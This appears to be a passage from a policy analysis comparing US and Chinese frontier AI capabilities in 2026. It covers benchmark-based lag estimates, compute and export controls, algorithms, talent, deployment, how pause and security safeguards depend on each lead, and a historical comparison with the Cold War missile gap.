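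Other figures give the lag in months, by asking how long ago an American model was as capable as the follower's best model is now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests in five fields, some of them private. It applied them to DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI (2026) and to a later Chinese model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

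In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3 on two indexes and found a different lag on each. The year's largest estimate of the gap, from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is a projection.

| Published | Source | Follower's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Stanford, in Caixin Global | Best Chinese model | 2.7% in performance |
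| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months on hacking |
| July | scaling01, from Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July | scaling01, from Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
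| October | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Straits Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% in score |
| November | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models in general | Up to 9 months, projected |

The best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so comparisons between open and closed models mostly involve the same models as comparisons between countries. The two comparisons can cover different periods, though. Epoch's four-month gap is an average since January 2026, while its average gap for all Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

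The sources also disagree about the trend. Bloomberg's gap shrank from 15% early in the year to 6% in June, as *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports, and then to 3% in October. AISI's lag on hacking also shrank; it had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. However, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares Epoch's figure with an average of three months in October 2025, which suggests that the gap grew slightly. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that CAISI's results showed the gap widening while Artificial Analysis' index showed it holding steady.

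### Turning points into months

On an index that rises steadily, the lag in months is

12 × (gap in points) / (points the frontier gains in a year).

Epoch finds that the frontier of its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At that rate, a gap of six points corresponds to about five months (12 × 6/14).

The lag usually looks shorter when measured just after a Chinese release than just after an American one. For example, Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, 6.1 points below the best American model listed at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7. That difference converts to a lag of 5.3 months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the lag rose to 6.6 months, although developers in either country can't have learned much about building AI in those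 three days.

Another method is to find an older American model with the same score, though there is rarely an exact match. GPT-5 had scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6 eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier, so by this method the lag was between five and eight months. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models, which smooths out the jumps but can hide a real change of pace. For Kimi K3, the trend lines on Epoch's index gave a lag of about six months, while comparison with the nearest American models gave 4.4 to 5.3 months.

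The estimated lag can depend a good deal on the method. Epoch reports that open-weight models were eight points behind on average, which would be almost seven months at 14 points a year, but it estimates the lag at four months. One likely reason is that the frontier rises in jumps, so counting back to the first closed model that beat the open one gives a shorter lag than counting back to the last closed model that the open one beat.

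The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of progress. The intervals for the leading American models are about as wide and, like Kimi's, extend further above the score than below it. Much of the error is therefore probably common to all the models and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Even so, a difference of a month or two between countries or companies could easily be noise.

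### When a test nears its ceiling

The conversion works only while the frontier has room to rise. CAISI's statistical method, which borrows from the scoring of school exams, helps explain why. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty d, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(d − θ)).

CAISI then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its May evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success on any task were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

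On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, this method predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 96% of the time, the predicted rate for GPT-5.5 is 99.7%. The gap in ability is the same, but the gap in scores is less than four points. If everyone kept using the same easy tasks as models improved, the follower would appear to catch up even if the gap in ability never changed.

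Scores from CAISI's July assessment show both situations:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| FrontierScience: expert scientific reasoning | 74.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| SMT 2025: advanced high-school mathematics | 97.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% |

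On the mathematics test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 finished ahead of one of the strongest American models, though within the margin of error, and 0.9 points behind GPT-5.5. If the best score on this test had risen by 0.7 points in the previous year, the formula would turn that 0.9-point gap into a lag of 15 months. But the test has only 58 problems, worth 1.7 points each, so solving one more would have put GLM-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.5. The formula divides by the yearly rise in the best score, so its results become meaningless as that rise approaches zero.

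DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, about 3% below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. The gap looks larger if one counts the points each model lost, because DeepSeek's lost about 14% more than Anthropic's. Neither percentage measures how many months behind DeepSeek was, because that depends on how fast the top score was rising. A gap of 2.3 points would be less than three months if the top score rose ten points a year, and more than a year if it rose two.

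Still, a ceiling can't explain the whole difference between Bloomberg's result and CAISI's. An American model whose odds of answering correctly were 14 times DeepSeek's would have scored about 98% on LiveBench, not 83.4%, unless many of the remaining questions were faulty or exceptionally hard. DeepSeek's September model was newer than the one CAISI tested and may have been much better. The other likely explanation is that the two organisations tested different skills.

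### Different tasks and familiar tests

Chinese models in 2026 were closest to American ones in mathematics and some kinds of coding, and further behind on unfamiliar software projects and hacking. An index that gives more weight to mathematics and those kinds of coding will show a smaller gap. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agentic tasks (which a model carries out in many steps with little supervision) and short coding problems. The index is therefore probably a good guide to everyday usefulness, but it is less suitable for judging who is closer to dangerous capabilities.

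The measured gap depends on the length of a task as well as its subject. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at following a long plan.

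Developers can also train for tests they know will appear in the rankings, and choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests therefore changed V4 Pro's estimated lag by about six months. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 tests, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. None of the 35 tests covered hacking or biology, and 24 covered vision or agentic work.

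The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it, which is more than the gap Bloomberg reported in October.

CAISI is part of the American government, and The Decoder suspects that it has a political agenda. Outsiders can't see some of its tests, so they have to take those results partly on trust. But AISI, which works for another government and used mostly different tests, also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks, which makes CAISI's similar figure more credible. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek is eight months behind across all five fields has no such check.

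### A revised index and a projected nine months

Companies that publish indexes replace tests that have become too easy, which leaves room for scores to rise but makes them hard to compare over time. Early in 2026, GLM-5 scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' index and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The Chinese score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed its method, not because Chinese models had become worse since February. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

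The gap on this index grew from 3 points to 18, but it is impossible to tell from those four scores how much of the change is real. Some of it probably is, because American companies released much stronger models in the meantime. ABC News also reported that Kimi K3 fell in the rankings over the summer, which suggests the same thing. But a proper comparison of February with November requires the old models' scores on the new index.

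The nine-month gap in the November reports is a projection, not a measurement. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and argues that the gap could grow to about nine months if tighter access to chips and better defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back. It also cites Epoch's comparison, in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That estimate is more useful for late 2026, although the US and China both have newer models.

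Most of the year's estimates put the gap between four and eight months, excluding the projection and the scores that nobody can convert into months. The one clear exception is scaling01's estimate of less than two months, which used Artificial Analysis data on a single Chinese release in the week when that release looked strongest.

### The gap between American companies

The leading American companies were much closer to each other than to Chinese companies. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

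The table uses Epoch's scores for the best model that each developer had released by 20 April 2026, with score differences converted to time at 14 points a year. The last column adds Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April through Project Glasswing. Epoch's index had no score for it, but scaling01 estimates a score of about 161 from Anthropic's own version of the index.

| Developer | Best model with a score | Score | Months behind OpenAI | Months behind Mythos Preview |
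|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 1.3 | Leader |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

Adding one missing model, Mythos Preview, to the index changes both who led and by how much. Without it, OpenAI led its closest American rival by about a month and China by about five months. With it, Anthropic led OpenAI by almost three months and China by about eight months.

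### What developers keep to themselves

Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the launch, though scaling01 notes it may not have been the final version. Comparisons of release dates leave out this period. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, perhaps because they test them more thoroughly, the real lead is larger than the gap between release dates. scaling01 thinks the extra testing alone might add a month to the lead.

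What matters is the difference between the two countries' delays:

true lead = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay.

Suppose the public lag is five months and American developers wait six weeks before releasing a model. If Chinese developers released theirs without delay, the American lead would be six and a half months. If they also waited six weeks, the lead would be five months, and if a Chinese project kept a model secret for four months, it would be two and a half. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the Chinese delay, and a secret government project would not appear in any of these indexes.

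Testers may also underestimate the models they have access to. AISI says its results probably rate open-weight models slightly too low, because it didn't try to get the most out of them. On the other hand, the indexes may understate the American lead, because they don't count how much computation a model needs to reach an answer. scaling01 points out that American models seem to need less, which would matter to a country running a million copies at once.

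### Which gap each safeguard depends on

In April 2026, a leading company that paused alone, or slowed down alone for alignment work, had a lead of one to three months to use. If a law had slowed every American company, it would have had five to eight months.

A planner needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, but almost all the figures for 2026 measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's level. The two are equal only if the follower gains those points as fast as the leader did. If the leader is six points ahead and has been gaining 14 points a year, it was at the follower's level about five months ago. A follower that gains ten points a year will need about seven months to make up the six points, and one that gains 18 will need only four. If past trends continue, scaling01's trend lines put Chinese models at Mythos Preview's level in March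 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

The value of protecting model weights from a foreign government depends on the American lead over China, including the part that comes from unreleased models. Public rankings leave that part out, so they make protecting the weights look less worthwhile than it is.

Safeguards against misuse depend on another gap, between closed and open-weight models in the skill that makes a model dangerous. AISI found a gap of four to seven months for hacking. It describes this as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that is equally good at hacking and remove its restrictions. It warns that the figure doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 gave an early indication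 in July, when it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

Bargaining depends on the national gap, but each government can choose the measure that suits its argument. An American negotiator could cite CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap as a reason for China to accept limits now, and a Chinese negotiator could cite the 3% gap on LiveBench in reply and suggest waiting a year.

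## Compute, algorithms, talent and deployment as separate leads

Benchmark scores compare finished models, so they can't alone show whether a country is ahead because it has more chips, better methods or better researchers, or how widely its people use its models. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, rated several such factors separately in May 2025 and found that in each one China either trailed the United States or had no clear lead. The American advantage is much larger in some factors than in others, and some of it could disappear within months.

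### Compute

A compute lead is an advantage in the computing power available for training and running AI. Its size depends on whether one counts chips by location or by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner and puts the share of five large American companies at over 70% at the end of 2025 and that of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, a ratio of about fourteen to one.

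The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total and raise its share of the world's computing power to roughly 8%. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

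The gap in production is wider still. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its expected output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

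Market shares within China can mislead readers about this gap. iXBT's *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei shipped 572,000. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new ones in that period. Smuggling or older stock may explain part of the conflict. Either way, Huawei can gain customers in China while the country's share of the world's computing power falls, as that share did up to the end of 2025.

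A leader can't lose installed chips as quickly as it can lose a secret, but it has to keep buying to stay ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the United States bought nothing more and China's stock tripled every year, a seven-to-one lead would last about 22 months. China's stock has been growing more slowly, so the lead would last longer.

Government policy could shorten the lead in compute. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the sale would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

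According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If a war over Taiwan shut down TSMC's factories, the United States would lose most of its new supply but keep the chips it had already installed.

### Export controls and rented chips

A leader can restore its compute lead by building faster or by slowing the follower down. The United States has tried the latter since October 2022, though its policy changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026.

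| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the rule |
| January 2026 | The government starts to judge sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them |
| November 2026 | The government restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule |

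The January change, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets a company sell China at most half as many chips of a given type as it has sold for use in the United States. The company also has to show that the exports won't delay American orders. But by the time the sales were possible, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, as Associated Press' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports.

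Chinese developers used to be able to get around the controls easily by renting chips abroad. They could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, and American rules generally allowed this. The November rule closes this gap, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit simply by dividing a large job among them. Centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need one too, because the American government thinks that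 buyers there may pass chips on to China.

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. There are early signs that losing access to rented chips hurts developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, delayed its releases because it could rent fewer chips. If the rule works, it could widen the American lead in usable compute within a few months, much faster than either country can build a chip factory.

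### Algorithms and the fast follower

Algorithms here means the methods that get more capability out of the same chips, including how a model is built, what data it learns from and how developers train it. Nobody publishes each country's share of these methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model in 2025 with about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for o1. Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative, and DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that the approach worked.

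A research idea seems to stay private for only a few months after a product reveals it. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. An idea can stay private for longer if the developer releases nothing. Reuters reported on an early form of OpenAI's reasoning work in November 2023, ten months before the o1 preview, and no rival had a comparable model when the preview came out.

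According to the fast-follower argument, AI systems that build their successors would not necessarily let the leader pull away for good, contrary to what many people expect. If an American developer uses its first model to help build a second, uses the second to build a third, and then releases the third, a Chinese developer could use that third model to help build a fourth without having paid for the first two. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, similarly worries that each generation copied through distillation locks in gains for China just as AI begins to speed up AI research. It notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

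Leaders may be able to protect their lead by keeping their best models internal. A follower that could advance only by copying would always be behind by at least the time the leader held each model back plus the time needed to copy it. If copying took a new training run of three months, the length Epoch uses for illustration, the follower would be at least three months behind if the leader released every model immediately, and at least six if the leader waited three months. But a company that holds back its best model gives up sales, and its domestic competitors may not wait. Holding models back also doesn't protect them from theft.

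The counterargument based on compute is stronger. Even with an identical model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. Epoch expects this difference to matter more over the next few years, and thinks it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same. A fast follower with fewer chips can therefore match the leader's model and still improve more slowly afterwards.

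Experiments also take up most of the compute that AI companies buy, so a country with more chips can test more ideas. Apart from better secrecy, testing more ideas is the main way to restore an algorithmic lead, but it doesn't guarantee one, because ideas spread both ways. American developers read DeepSeek's papers, so copying narrows the gap less than it would if only the follower copied.

### Talent

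A talent lead is an advantage in the number and quality of people who can do frontier research. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the American think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of these researchers working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. The share with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%, so American institutions still depended heavily on people educated there.

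Most leading Chinese researchers who move to the United States stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up on 100 who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. Pay is probably one reason. Epoch finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

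China relies less and less on researchers who have gone abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found in 2025 that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers they could trace had never studied or worked outside China. Some researchers do return, such as Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI in 2025 and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Recent policies may encourage more such moves. In September 2025 the United States put a $100,000 fee on many new applications for skilled-worker visas, and weeks later China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists.

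A country can lose a few important people in a month, along with what they know. Losing or training a whole research workforce takes years. A government trying to regain a talent lead can make immigration easier fairly quickly, but researchers also want chips to work with, so the country with more compute has an advantage in recruiting.

### Deployment and Ding's argument

A deployment lead means that a country's people, companies and armed forces use AI more widely or to better effect. It isn't clear which country has this lead. American developers earn far more. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together have about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Chinese firms charge less, and many of their users run open-weight models without paying the developer, so revenue understates how much people use Chinese models.

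Surveys of AI use in China and the United States are hard to compare. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 37% of the population. The Pew Research Center reported in the same month that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, a figure that excludes children and all other AI products. China has a clearer advantage in industry. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics, though many of these robots use little AI.

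Evidence on the US and Chinese militaries' use of AI mostly concerns purchases. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters found several Chinese military tenders that year for DeepSeek's models. These contracts and tenders don't establish how well soldiers use the models.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that deployment matters more to national power than being first. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity in many industries but only after decades of adaptation. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in new chemical industries, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine-made, interchangeable parts through American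 manufacturing, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and the United States stayed ahead.

In testimony to a congressional committee in 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models, adoption and uses in the physical world than in artificial general intelligence. Ding has been sceptical that China will win. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he found China much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

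The main objection is that AI could move faster than earlier technologies. Electricity spread too slowly for a six-month lead in generators to have mattered, but if AI takes over AI research, the first country to get there might gain a military advantage before anyone else could adopt the technology, as Aschenbrenner expects. Ding's cases can't rule this out, since no earlier technology could improve itself. If Ding is right about AI, a country that pauses frontier training loses very little power as long as its companies keep adopting the models they already have.

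A deployment lead takes a long time to lose or regain because it depends on training engineers, reorganising firms and agreeing on technical standards. Cheaper models also help a country deploy AI, including the other country's models if it releases the weights.

### Which safeguards each lead supports

A pause in frontier training affects each dimension differently, and a government can't trade them all.

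| Lead in | After a six-month pause in frontier training | Use in a negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Survives if the leader keeps buying chips | The leader can offer, limit or withdraw access |
| Algorithms | Mostly leaks away | Weak, because an idea is hard to take back |
| Talent | Mostly stays, though some people may leave for projects that are still running | Governments can ease visas but can't promise that anyone will move |
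| Deployment | Can grow, because firms keep adopting existing models | The leader can offer access to its market |

The leader may get more leverage in a negotiation from chips it rents out than from chips it sells. Once China has an H200, the United States can't get it back, but it can cut off China's access to a data centre in Malaysia if an agreement collapses. The November rule therefore lets American negotiators offer licences as a concession. China evidently values the access, because it complained that the rule broke understandings between the two governments. China's preference for domestic chips has made American ones less valuable as a concession, although demand in China still exceeded supply in June.

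Security matters most for algorithms, which someone can carry away in their head. It matters somewhat less for a country with a large compute lead, because a thief would have fewer chips to run the stolen model on. Time for alignment work also depends on compute, because a developer that stops training can use the idle chips for safety research.

### A country ahead only in compute

Suppose country A has eight times as much compute as country B, their algorithms are equally good, and B's industry uses AI more widely. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an IFP estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute is worth about 13 months, about half of which is removed by the follower's distillation. At the same rate per doubling, A's eightfold advantage is worth about five months after distillation.

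Now suppose A stops training frontier models for six months but keeps buying chips and following B's research. B continues at full speed. When A resumes, its next model takes three months to train and uses its full compute advantage. The table shows each country's best model in months of progress from A's starting level.

| Month | A's best model | B's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
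| 6, when A resumes training | 0 | 1 |
| 9, when A's new model is ready | 9 | 4 |

A is behind for four months and then regains its full lead. If its five-month lead had instead come from secret methods, with equal compute, B would have worked out most of those methods during the pause, and A would be level with B at best in month 9.

So A can pause for only two months without losing first place, because its next model takes three months to train and has to be ready by month 5. It can pause for six months if it accepts four months in second place, which is probably tolerable while people still do most AI research. Once AI systems do most of it, B might use those four months to build a lead that A's extra chips couldn't overcome.

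A also has some room for strict security, because B could run only an eighth as many copies of a stolen model. But the two countries' algorithms are equally good, so security that slowed A's researchers would soon put A behind on methods, and it would then get less out of its chips.

B's companies need chips to run the AI they have deployed, so B may accept limits in exchange for them. But transferring chips shrinks the compute advantage that allows A to pause. If A transfers enough to cut that advantage from eightfold to fourfold, its lead after copying falls to a little over three months. A should therefore offer rented access, or sell chips only once B has accepted a pause of its own. A's lag in deployment matters least here, because its firms can adopt existing models during the pause.

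This analysis treats A as a single decision-maker, but a company in A could use the national advantage to pause only if its domestic rivals paused too.

### How closely the four leads move together

Over several years, leads in compute, algorithms, talent and deployment reinforce each other. Revenue from deployment pays for chips, chips attract researchers and let them run more experiments, and better methods produce models that more people want to use. A country that permanently lost its compute lead would probably lose its other leads in time.

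Leads in compute, algorithms, talent and deployment can diverge over the months in which a developer might pause or negotiate. Chow reports that when the United States introduced its first chip controls in October 2022, some experts put it three or more years ahead of China. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average. The early estimate may have been too high, but Chinese developers evidently stayed close without matching American compute. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap has changed little overall.

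Separate leads make it less likely that every safeguard will fail at once. In the earlier invented example, a single lead collapsed 20% of the time, each safeguard then failed with probability 80% (otherwise 5%), and all four failed together in about 8.2% of cases. Suppose instead that pausing and bargaining depend on a compute lead, that alignment time and security depend on an algorithmic lead, and that each lead collapses independently 20% of the time. Both safeguards in a pair then fail with probability

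0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13,

and all four fail with probability 0.13², or about 1.7%. This is a fifth of the figure for a single lead but still ten times the 0.16% for fully independent safeguards. The real risk is probably somewhere between 1.7% and 8.2% on these assumptions, because compute and algorithms are linked.

A lasting loss of compute would weaken all four safeguards, so in that case it is fair to describe them as depending on a single shared variable. That description fits poorly if a research idea leaks or a Chinese developer releases a strong model. Either event could shorten the measured lead by months, but the United States would still have most of the world's AI chips, and therefore much of its ability to pause and recover.

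## The missile gap and the difference between perceived and actual leads

A country's leaders decide whether they can risk slowing down based on the lead they think they have, and they can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many American politicians, generals and intelligence analysts believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. They called this the missile gap. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and documents on the episode, Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

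### Sputnik, the Gaither report and Kennedy's campaign

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch did not surprise the American government, according to Ryan and Keeley in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, but neither the press nor the public believed President Dwight Eisenhower when he said he wasn't worried.

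Five weeks after Sputnik, a group of experts called the Security Resources Panel gave Eisenhower a secret report, usually called the Gaither report after the panel's first head. The *Report to the President* (1957) warned that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. The panel feared that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. It proposed spreading the bombers over more airfields, keeping them ready to take off within minutes, and raising the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600.

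The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by claiming in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter (1975) found in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an official CIA history, that the agency's analysts were treating this claim as fact by June.

Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap when he ran for re-election in 1958 and for president in 1960. "We are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union," he said, in a passage quoted at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, and he blamed complacency and budget cuts. Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt the gap, but many of them came from spy flights that he couldn't mention in public.

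### The forecasts and the actual force

In November 1957 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it made an all-out effort. The United States planned to have 24 by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

The evidence for the figure of 500 was weak. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces it to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had assumed that a Moscow factory built bombers in batches of ten, and that the Soviet Union wanted about 500 to attack targets in the United States. CIA economists studied the numbers on the planes' tails and found batches of only five. After Sputnik, Kaplan writes, Air Force analysts kept the 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". In 1958 the agencies repeated the figure in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles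 and Space Vehicles*, with a footnote explaining that they had chosen it arbitrarily to illustrate what Soviet industry could produce. Readers could still easily mistake it for a prediction.

From 1960 the agencies counted launchers, because a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. They also recorded their disagreements. The table combines figures from Parkinson and Potter with those from two declassified estimates, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* and its *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

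| Date of estimate | Agency | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | At least 120 | 550 |
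| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "A few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| | **Actual number** | **4** | **91** |

The joint forecast of February 1960 overestimated the number of Soviet launchers for the following year by a factor of 35 to 50. Even the Army and Navy, which came closest that summer, expected more than 12 times as many launchers as the Soviet Union had. The forecasts for mid-1963 were less wrong because a newer Soviet missile was entering service by then. The joint estimate of September 1961 was right about 1963.

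### How the error lasted

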